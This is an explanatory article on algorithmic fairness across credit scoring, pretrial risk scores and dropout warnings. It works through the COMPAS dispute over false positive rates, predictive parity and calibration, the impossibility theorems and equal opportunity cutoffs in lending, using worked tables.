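# Algorithmic fairness in lending, recidivism prediction and education: the main cases compared

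## How the three kinds of decision work

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical predictions about people, and the decisions based on them, treat different individuals and groups. Much of the field grew out of lending, criminal justice and education. Lenders estimate who will repay a loan. Courts estimate who will return to crime (recidivism), which they usually measure as a new arrest. Schools estimate who will drop out, and occasionally what grade a pupil would have earned in an exam. In each setting, somebody turns a person's past into a number, and a person or software uses it to grant or withhold something.

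A few cases have shaped how people think about unfair algorithms. They include COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants that set off a public dispute in 2016; a set of American credit scores from 2003; the grades a formula gave pupils in England in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic; and Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Readers need only a few terms to follow the arguments about these cases, and those terms are easiest to learn from ordinary decisions.

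### From records to outcome

When a person in the United States applies for a mortgage, credit bureaus, which are companies that gather reports from lenders, already hold a file on the applicant. FICO, whose score is the standard American measure of credit risk, uses repayment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, new applications and types of credit. To learn how these facts relate to repayment, the company compares people's credit behavior at two points 24 months apart, according to FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. A **score** is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome, and a higher FICO score means a safer borrower.

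The lender still needs a **cutoff**, the score at which the decision changes. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, gives the example of a lender that wants odds of repayment of at least 20 to 1, or about 95 repaid loans in every 100. The lender accepts applicants above the cutoff and rejects those below it. Fishelson-Holstine, then a vice president at the company that makes the FICO score, says the odds at a given score vary between lenders and over time, so each lender has to find its own cutoff. Credit officers can override the result, though bank examiners treat frequent overrides as a possible sign of discrimination.

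Cutoffs can also be hard for applicants to see. Until November 2025 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, required a credit score of at least 620 for loans that went through its underwriting software. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) replaced that number with a minimum standard based on the software's own assessment of credit risk factors. There is still a cutoff for eligibility, but an applicant can no longer find it by looking up a credit score. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) states that the lender remains responsible for meeting the law on whether the borrower can afford the loan. The outcome is whether the borrower pays or falls behind over the following months, so there is none to record for an applicant whom the lender refused.

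When police arrest someone in Utah, a judge has to decide before any trial whether the person may go home, and on what conditions. Judges ordinarily weigh the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains. Dozens of American jurisdictions give the judge risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The PSA uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal history, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, an organization that helps courts use the tool. Each fact carries a fixed number of points, which convert into a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Unlike with a credit score, a higher number means more risk.

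Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning these scores into a recommendation, so the cutoff is a local policy choice. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation, and often do. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in four Utah counties, where judges saw the PSA in half of the experiment. They worked from paper files, with no hearing and no argument from either side. The files gave the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account, and judges could also look up criminal history. Judges set cash bail against a PSA recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. Counting only the cases with a release recommendation, the rates were roughly 80% and 72%. Seeing the score made some difference, but judges still set cash bail in most cases where the recommendation was release.

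The judge's decision also does not fully determine who goes home. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a related trial in Wisconsin in which some people paid their cash bail and left, while others who owed nothing up front stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities had asked the jail to hold them. The outcome, a missed court date or a new arrest, can only occur while the person is out.

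The school example concerns a pupil about to enter ninth grade in Wisconsin between 2012 and 2023, when the state ran its Dropout Early Warning System. The system used the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools and state test results, together with the pupil's school and demographic attributes (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*). Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier cohorts had graduated on time. Those cohorts could be fairly old, because the state had to wait for pupils to finish school before it could use their data. For example, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16 (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin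 Public Schools*, 2023).

The statewide cutoff was 78.5, and each score had a margin of error. With a margin of 3 points, a pupil who scored 70 got a high-risk label, one who scored 77 got a moderate label because the margin included the cutoff, and one who scored 90 got a low-risk label. Schools saw these labels as red, yellow or green beside each name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Each school then decided how to respond. The state advised counselors to look at high-risk pupils first, but it prescribed no particular help and kept no systematic record of what pupils received, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Whether a pupil graduated on time was known four years later.

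### Counting the errors

Any of these systems will be wrong about some people. To see how researchers count the mistakes, imagine 100 people and a score that flags 30 of them as likely to have a bad outcome, such as a default, a new arrest or a failure to graduate. Suppose for now that everyone's outcome becomes known and that being flagged doesn't affect it.

| | Outcome happens | Outcome does not happen | Total |
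|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, here 25 of 100, or 25%. It describes the people, or at least the records about them, so moving the cutoff does not change it.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people who were flagged among those who do not go on to have the outcome. Here it is 15 of 75, or 20%. The **false negative rate** is the share who were not flagged among those who do have the outcome. Here it is 10 of 25, or 40%.

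The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Here, 15 of the 30 flagged people have it, or 50%. This measure is easy to confuse with the error rates because the 15 wrongly flagged people enter both calculations, but the denominators differ. Those 15 people are 20% of everyone without the outcome and 50% of everyone with a flag.

Moving the cutoff changes the balance between the two kinds of error. If a stricter rule flags only 15 people, of whom 10 have the outcome, the false positive rate falls from 20% to about 7% and two thirds of the flags are now correct, but the false negative rate rises from 40% to 60%. Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once, while a different cutoff on the same scores can only trade one for the other.

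Wisconsin labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk each year. Perdomo and colleagues found that fewer than 70% of these pupils graduated on time, compared with around 90% of pupils statewide. Most high-risk pupils therefore still graduated on time, but their risk of not doing so was about three times the statewide rate.

### What a "positive" means

In statistics, a "positive" is a prediction that an outcome will happen, whether or not that outcome is good. This causes a lot of confusion when people compare fields.

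A positive prediction is a burden for a defendant. If the 100 people in the table are defendants, the 15 false positives face cash bail or detention even though they would not have committed new offenses. The 10 false negatives are released and commit new offenses, or are at least arrested for them.

Lenders often describe their decisions the other way round, with repayment as the predicted outcome and approval as the positive decision. If a lender refuses loans to the 30 flagged people in the same group of 100, it approves 70, of whom 60 repay and 10 default. The base rate is now 75%, the share who would repay. The false positive rate is the share of the 25 people who would default who got a loan, 10 of 25 or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of the 75 people who would repay who were refused, 15 of 75 or 20%. The two error rates have swapped, though the decisions are the same. A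 high false positive rate means needless detention in court, but under this description of lending it may mean that the lender is generous or careless with its money.

Researchers who compare datasets have to account for whether a positive prediction helps or harms the person. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one method of adjusting cutoffs on eight datasets, using the ratio of one group's rate of positive predictions to another's. For law students the model predicted passing the bar exam, so a low ratio was bad for the minority group, but for loans it predicted default, so a high ratio was bad for poorer applicants.

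A school flag can help or harm a pupil, depending on what the school does with it. If the pupil gets a tutor, a false positive wastes some of the school's money but does the pupil little harm. A false negative is more serious, because a pupil who needed help got none. If the flag mostly leads teachers to expect less of the pupil, the false positive is the more serious error. The error rate alone can't show which of these is happening, so someone also has to find out how the school used the flags.

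The invented table also left out the effect of the decision itself. In the records, a pupil who graduates because a counselor stepped in looks the same as a false alarm. Imai and colleagues raise a similar problem with bail, where a risk score estimates what would happen without intervention, not how much the intervention would help. Lending and bail also have the problem of selective labels, which means that outcomes exist only for people who received one particular decision.

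The comparison below describes who is harmed when a score overstates or understates a person's risk, rather than using the terms "positive" and "negative".

| | Loan application | Pretrial release | Dropout warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Repayment or default | Missed court date or new arrest | On-time graduation |
| Action that follows | Approval, refusal or a higher price | Release, cash bail or detention | Extra help, or none |
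| Who pays if risk looks too high | Applicant who would have repaid | Defendant who would have stayed out of trouble | School, for unneeded help; pupil, if the label sticks |
| Who pays if risk looks too low | Lender; borrower with an unaffordable debt | Victims of new crimes; the court | Pupil who gets no help |
| Outcome seen for everyone? | No, only for loans granted | No, only for time out of jail | Largely, though not what help pupils received |
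| Final decision | Lender, often through software | Judge | School staff |

### Why a few cases became the standard ones

Most institutions that use scores never become an example in a research paper. The ones that did usually had data that outsiders could examine, a harm that readers could picture, and a public dispute. COMPAS had all three. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, built a dataset of defendants from Broward County, Florida. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes it as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. The school cases had identifiable pupils and angry public arguments, but less open data. The 2003 credit scores gave researchers useful figures, but there was no single scandal.

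Researchers tend to reuse datasets that are public and familiar. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 118 uses of Adult, a set of American census records for predicting income, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit, a set of loan records. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once. The same three datasets were still common among the 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), where 48 used Adult, 37 German Credit and 30 COMPAS. Eleven used Student Performance, the main education dataset, which has only 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese.

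Many papers test for sex discrimination on the popular German Credit dataset, although Fabris and colleagues point to documentation showing that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from it. Results on one dataset also often fail to hold on another. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for reducing unfairness on 136 combinations of dataset and protected trait, and no method was consistently best. Narla found that adjusting cutoffs narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of 14 tests where the gap was initially large, and widened it in 3 of 4 where there was hardly any gap. Four tests are too few to show when adjusting cutoffs widens the gap, and the five failures among the large gaps reversed under one of two measurement checks, a minimum group size or cutoffs fitted on separate data.

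## The COMPAS dispute over error rates and calibration

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, turned the choice between these measures into a public argument. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. According to the Dartmouth College news release *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the company developed COMPAS in 1998, and courts had used it to assess more than a million people by 2018. The questionnaire asks about prior arrests, criminal behavior among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not about race.

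In May 2016 ProPublica reported that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe analyzed the same records from Broward County, Florida, and replied that it was not.

### What ProPublica counted

The county sheriff gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, as Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) had done for the county in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. In a check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

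ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if a new offense within two years led to a jail booking, which is an imperfect measure of whether they committed a new crime. It excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. It had enough follow-up data on 7,214 defendants to calculate error rates.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as flagged, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. These are ProPublica's counts for the two largest groups.

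| Black defendants | Low score | Flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low score | Flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate depends only on the first row of each table. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The false negative rate, from the second row, was lower for Black defendants (28.0%) than for white defendants (47.7%). COMPAS therefore more often overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated that of white defendants.

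Northpointe objected that medium scores should not count as flags. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

A longer criminal record does not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at defendants with no new arrest and found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

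### Northpointe's reply

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates, and it used the "Flagged" column of each table to compare the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest. Of the 2,174 flagged Black defendants, 1,369 (63%) had a new arrest, compared with 505 of the 854 flagged white defendants (59%). By this measure, a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

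Northpointe was appealing to **predictive parity**, which means that among flagged people, the outcome occurs equally often in each group. If Y = 1 stands for a new arrest, S for the score and c for the highest score that does not count as a flag, predictive parity requires

P(Y = 1 | S > c, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S > c, white).

Here P means probability, and the terms after the vertical bar describe the group it applies to. The two groups in Broward County differed by four percentage points, so COMPAS approximately met the condition.

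Other defenders of COMPAS pointed to **calibration**, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, white), for every score s.

Calibration compares the two groups' rearrest rates at each score, while predictive parity compares them among all flagged people, so a score can have the first property without the second. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people who score 5 are arrested again, as are 80% of those who score 9. If most flagged people in one group score 5 and most in the other score 9, the score is calibrated, but flagged people in the second group are more likely to be arrested again. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and that it met predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and every higher one.

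ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the company point by point. One argument used the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a new arrest who had higher scores, divided by the share of people without a new arrest who had higher scores. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but its own tables show the opposite, with rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and it raised them more for white defendants, but from a lower base rate.

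### Why the two sets of figures go together

Chouldechova showed that one equation relates the measures the two sides cited. In it, p is the base rate in a group, PPV is the share of its flagged members who had the outcome, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates.

Start with a group of N people. Of these, pN have the outcome, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

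FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Both of ProPublica's tables fit the equation, as any table of this kind must.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

The first column reflects base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Combining the white PPV and FNR with the Black base rate gives a false positive rate of 1.059 × 0.691 × 0.523, or about 38.3%. That is almost 15 percentage points higher than the white rate, although a flag is exactly as reliable and the score misses the same share of people who have a new arrest. In a real group with a higher base rate, the PPV and FNR would probably differ too, but the calculation shows that a large gap in false positive rates can exist without any difference in how reliable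 the flags are.

If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, unless the score flags nobody wrongly or nobody correctly. Suppose a court required flags in the Broward data to be as reliable for Black defendants as they were for white defendants, at 59%, and required the lower white false positive rate for both groups. Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. Alternatively, the court could give both groups the error rates of the whole sample, a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%. According to the equation, the rearrest rate among flagged people would then be 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, which would justify Northpointe's complaint.

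The gap in false positive rates matters in practice if a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Real judges don't follow scores mechanically, but if they gave everyone flagged the longer of two penalties, the average penalty for defendants with no new arrest would differ between the two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by that gap. If a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend on average 6.4 days longer there than white defendants with no new arrest.

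### An error in the two-year data

The base rates in these calculations are too high. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's court records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. This added 998 people to the file, all with a new arrest.

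Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows what happens to the figures in the dispute.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| New arrests among flagged | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the error did not affect them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of scores as the others who were rearrested. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. Northpointe's figures change more, because the company used the same file in its reply and did not notice the mistake. With the error corrected, a flagged white defendant was slightly more likely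 to avoid a new arrest than to be rearrested.

The correction also makes base rates slightly more important to the argument. Putting the Black base rate into the white figures raises the false positive rate from 23.5% to about 41% with the corrected counts, rather than 38% with the uncorrected ones.

### The general theorem

Chouldechova's equation applies to a score with a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff at all. They asked for three things:

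- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is stricter than the definition above, because the score must also equal the actual rate.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

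The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

A short piece of algebra shows why. If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score must equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome, and y the average of people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

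The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score will. Giving everyone the same score meets them, though it does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates, so replacing the software with a person does not avoid it.

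The theorem concerns average scores, so it leaves open whether a calibrated score can have equal error rates at a particular cutoff. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the conditions under which this is possible and presents a version of COMPAS that keeps calibration and removes the gap in error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, such a score cannot also have predictive parity when base rates differ. The theorem also treats outcomes as fixed, and some researchers argue that the conflict can disappear when decisions affect outcomes.

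### Accuracy and secrecy

COMPAS is far too inaccurate to meet the exception for perfect prediction. In ProPublica's data, it classified 65% of defendants correctly. In Barenstein's corrected data, it classified 66% correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for 64%. Overall accuracy is a harsh test for a tool mainly meant to rank people, and COMPAS does rank them better than chance. ProPublica found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores.

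In a much-cited experiment, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether untrained people could predict recidivism as well as COMPAS. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, they recruited 400 people online, showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than these participants. A simple formula with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, performed nearly as well as COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137 inputs.

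equivant responded to the experiment in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company said that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. It also objected that the researchers had not validated their results on a separate sample. The first objection corrects a mistake, but it doesn't affect the finding that two facts about a person predict recidivism almost as well as the commercial product.

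Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the human judgment experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people in all three of the other datasets they tried. The original experiment is therefore good evidence about COMPAS in Broward County but weak evidence against statistical prediction in general. All the Broward figures describe people assessed in 2013 and 2014, so they cannot establish how well COMPAS works for defendants today.

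Outsiders could miscount the inputs because Northpointe keeps its formula secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of it from the Broward data. They concluded that the score depends nonlinearly on age, so a year's difference matters more at some ages than at others. After removing this age effect, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

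This conflicts with another of ProPublica's findings. Using a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, later arrests, age and sex, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table shows that it used three age bands instead, but these still treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. The 45% figure is therefore less reliable than the gap in false positive rates, which doesn't depend on assumptions about the effect of age.

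Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. They think the argument about fairness distracted people from the secrecy of the COMPAS formula, which would be easier to fix. With an open formula, a defendant could check the calculation and dispute a wrong entry. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) adds that secret scores may violate a defendant's right to due process. However, a published formula could still distribute its errors unfairly, as the age-only model did by ProPublica's standard.

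### Do unequal false positive rates show unfairness?

ProPublica's argument has four premises.

1. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has done nothing to deserve treatment as a danger.
2. A flag exposes a defendant to a real burden, such as cash bail or jail.
3. COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants who had no new arrest, and 23% of such white defendants.
4. If people have an equal claim to avoid a burden, a procedure that puts it on one racial group much more often than another is unfair to that group.

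It follows that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants.

The first premise is hard to reject, and the third still holds after the data are corrected. The second depends on how people use the score. Some courts, like some schools, use risk scores to decide who gets help. Imagine two schools where 30% and 10% of pupils fail to graduate. In both, 30% of flagged pupils fail to graduate, and the system flags only half of the pupils who fail. By Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rates are 50% and 13%. If flagged pupils get a tutor, those at the first school have little reason to object. In bail hearings, the same gap could mean that many more people in one group are jailed when they would not have reoffended.

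Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject it because a judge cannot know in advance who will reoffend and has only an estimate of risk. They argue that fairness means applying the same cutoff to everyone, so that two people with equal risk get the same decision. If one group has a larger share of its members above the cutoff, it will usually have a higher false positive rate, even when the estimates are accurate and the judge has no prejudice. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up in how a judge treats people at the cutoff, or margin, but error rates also count people far from it.

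Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example based on new arrests for violent offenses in the Broward data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. In the example, society considers detention worthwhile at a risk of 25% or more. To equalize the false positive rates, a court would have to detain white defendants with a risk of about 17% or more, but Black defendants only from about 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two numbers, but its explanation requires this order.) The court would then jail white defendants with a risk of 20%, which is too low to justify detention, and release Black defendants with a risk of 30%, which is high enough. Since most violence occurs between people who know each other, much of the resulting harm would fall on the released defendants' own communities.

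The false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 500 Black residents for minor drug offenses, and all of them got low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% (805 of 1,795) to 35% (805 of 2,295). Nobody would be better off, and 500 people would have an arrest record. Throwing away information can have the same effect. In the violence example, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores for Black defendants steadily less informative, and the two false positive rates became equal when those scores were barely better than guessing.

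In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes people who each receive a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm reports that chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It is hard to see how this algorithm could treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

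Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Among people predicted to get heads, 75% do in room A and 60% do in room B.

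The example counts against both sides in the COMPAS dispute, because the algorithm in it violates both Northpointe's predictive parity and ProPublica's equal error rates. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines, he rejects all but calibration as requirements of fairness. He accepts that violating the others may be evidence of unfairness, but denies that a violation is unfair in itself.

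Critics reply that defendants differ from coins in ways that matter. Hedden himself points out that the rooms have no history of oppression and no influence on how the coins land, whereas race affects both people's lives and the records used to produce a score. A coin's label also gives the true chance for that coin, while a COMPAS score reflects what happened to other people with similar answers. *People Are Not Coins* accepts that equal error rates are not necessary for every automated system. But it argues that they are still relevant, and may be necessary, for some of the most widely used systems, according to a co-author's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

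In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) offers a reason to keep examining errors. She connects predictive parity with what a judge should believe about a defendant, and the balance between false positives and false negatives with how the court treats people. In ProPublica's tables, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. In effect, the system erred toward caution with Black defendants and toward leniency with white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that a single cutoff produces this pattern whenever risk differs between groups. Hellman treats the imbalance as a possible sign of unfairness rather than proof of it.

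The objections succeed against the fourth premise as a general rule. The coin and drug-arrest examples show that the gap in false positive rates can appear or shrink for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. But the defense of a single cutoff assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a wrongful detention does equal harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that either assumption can fail, and that greater social harm from detaining Black defendants might justify different cutoffs. The gap in Broward County is best read as a measure of who is harmed by mistakes. It is a good reason to demand a justification for the system, but not enough to show that the system is unfair.

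### A calibrated score that still discriminates

Calibration withstood criticism in this dispute better than the other measures, but it is a weak guarantee of fairness. One problem is that a score calibrated across one set of groups may not be calibrated across another. In Broward County, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5, so a judge who relied on the score would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

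Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently.

Few philosophers who require calibration would claim that it is enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without recording their race, so it bases its score only on zip code. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply from two neighborhoods, East and West. In East, 20% of borrowers of either race default, and in West 5% do. The bank lends only where the risk is 10% or less, so it refuses everyone from East. If 900 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants live there, the bank refuses 90% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants.

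The score is perfectly calibrated, because people with the same score default equally often whatever their race. But suppose half the applicants in East have steady incomes and a default risk of 5%, while the other half have a risk of 35%. The bank could tell them apart by asking about income, and 450 of the Black applicants it refused would then qualify. Its choice not to ask resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods.

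A calibration check would not detect the problem, which shows up in the refusal rates among applicants who would have repaid. Among them, the bank refuses 720 of 815 Black applicants (88%) and 80 of 935 white applicants (9%).

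## Equal opportunity and cutoffs in credit scoring

A comparison of Black and white applicants who would have repaid exposed the bank in the zip-code example. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) turned this comparison into a rule for setting cutoffs and tried it on American credit scores.

### Three rules for setting cutoffs

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Each applicant has a score from 1 to 4, and applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group. The numbers in parentheses are how many would repay.

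| Score | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 90% | 60 (54) | 10 (9) |
| 3 | 60% | 25 (15) | 35 (21) |
| 2 | 40% | 5 (2) | 15 (6) |
| 1 | 10% | 10 (1) | 40 (4) |
| Total | | 100 (72) | 100 (40) |

If the lender makes money only on applicants who score 4 and uses a single cutoff, it lends to 60 people in group A and 10 in group B. If it then has to follow a fairness rule and keeps group A's cutoff at 4, the way it must lend to group B depends on the rule.

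**Demographic parity** means that the lender approves each group at the same rate:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

The lender approves 60% of group A, so it has to approve 60% of group B, which takes a cutoff of 2.

**Equal opportunity** means that the lender approves people who would repay at the same rate in each group:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B).

In group A, 75% of the people who would repay get loans (54 of 72). A cutoff of 3 in group B gives the same rate (30 of 40). Equal opportunity places no condition on people who would default.

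**Equalized odds** keeps the equal opportunity condition and adds one for people who would default:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B).

The equal opportunity cutoffs fail this test because the lender would approve 6 of the 28 future defaulters in group A (21%) and 15 of the 60 in group B (25%). The only cutoffs that pass are those that approve everyone or no one. Each group's cutoff sets the approval rates for both its repayers and its defaulters, so changing one rate also changes the other.

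A lottery solves this problem. In group A, the lender could refuse one randomly chosen applicant among the 60 who score 4, and approve two randomly chosen applicants from the 40 with lower scores. On average, it would still approve 54 of the 72 people who would repay (75%), but now 7 of the 28 who would default (25%). Both rates are the same as in group B. The method of Hardt and colleagues uses two cutoffs for a group where one is not enough. The lender approves everyone above the higher cutoff, refuses everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between.

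The lottery works by making decisions about group A less accurate. Equalized odds generally limits accuracy for every group to what the lender can achieve for the group it predicts worst. Two people in the same group with the same score can also get different decisions purely by chance.

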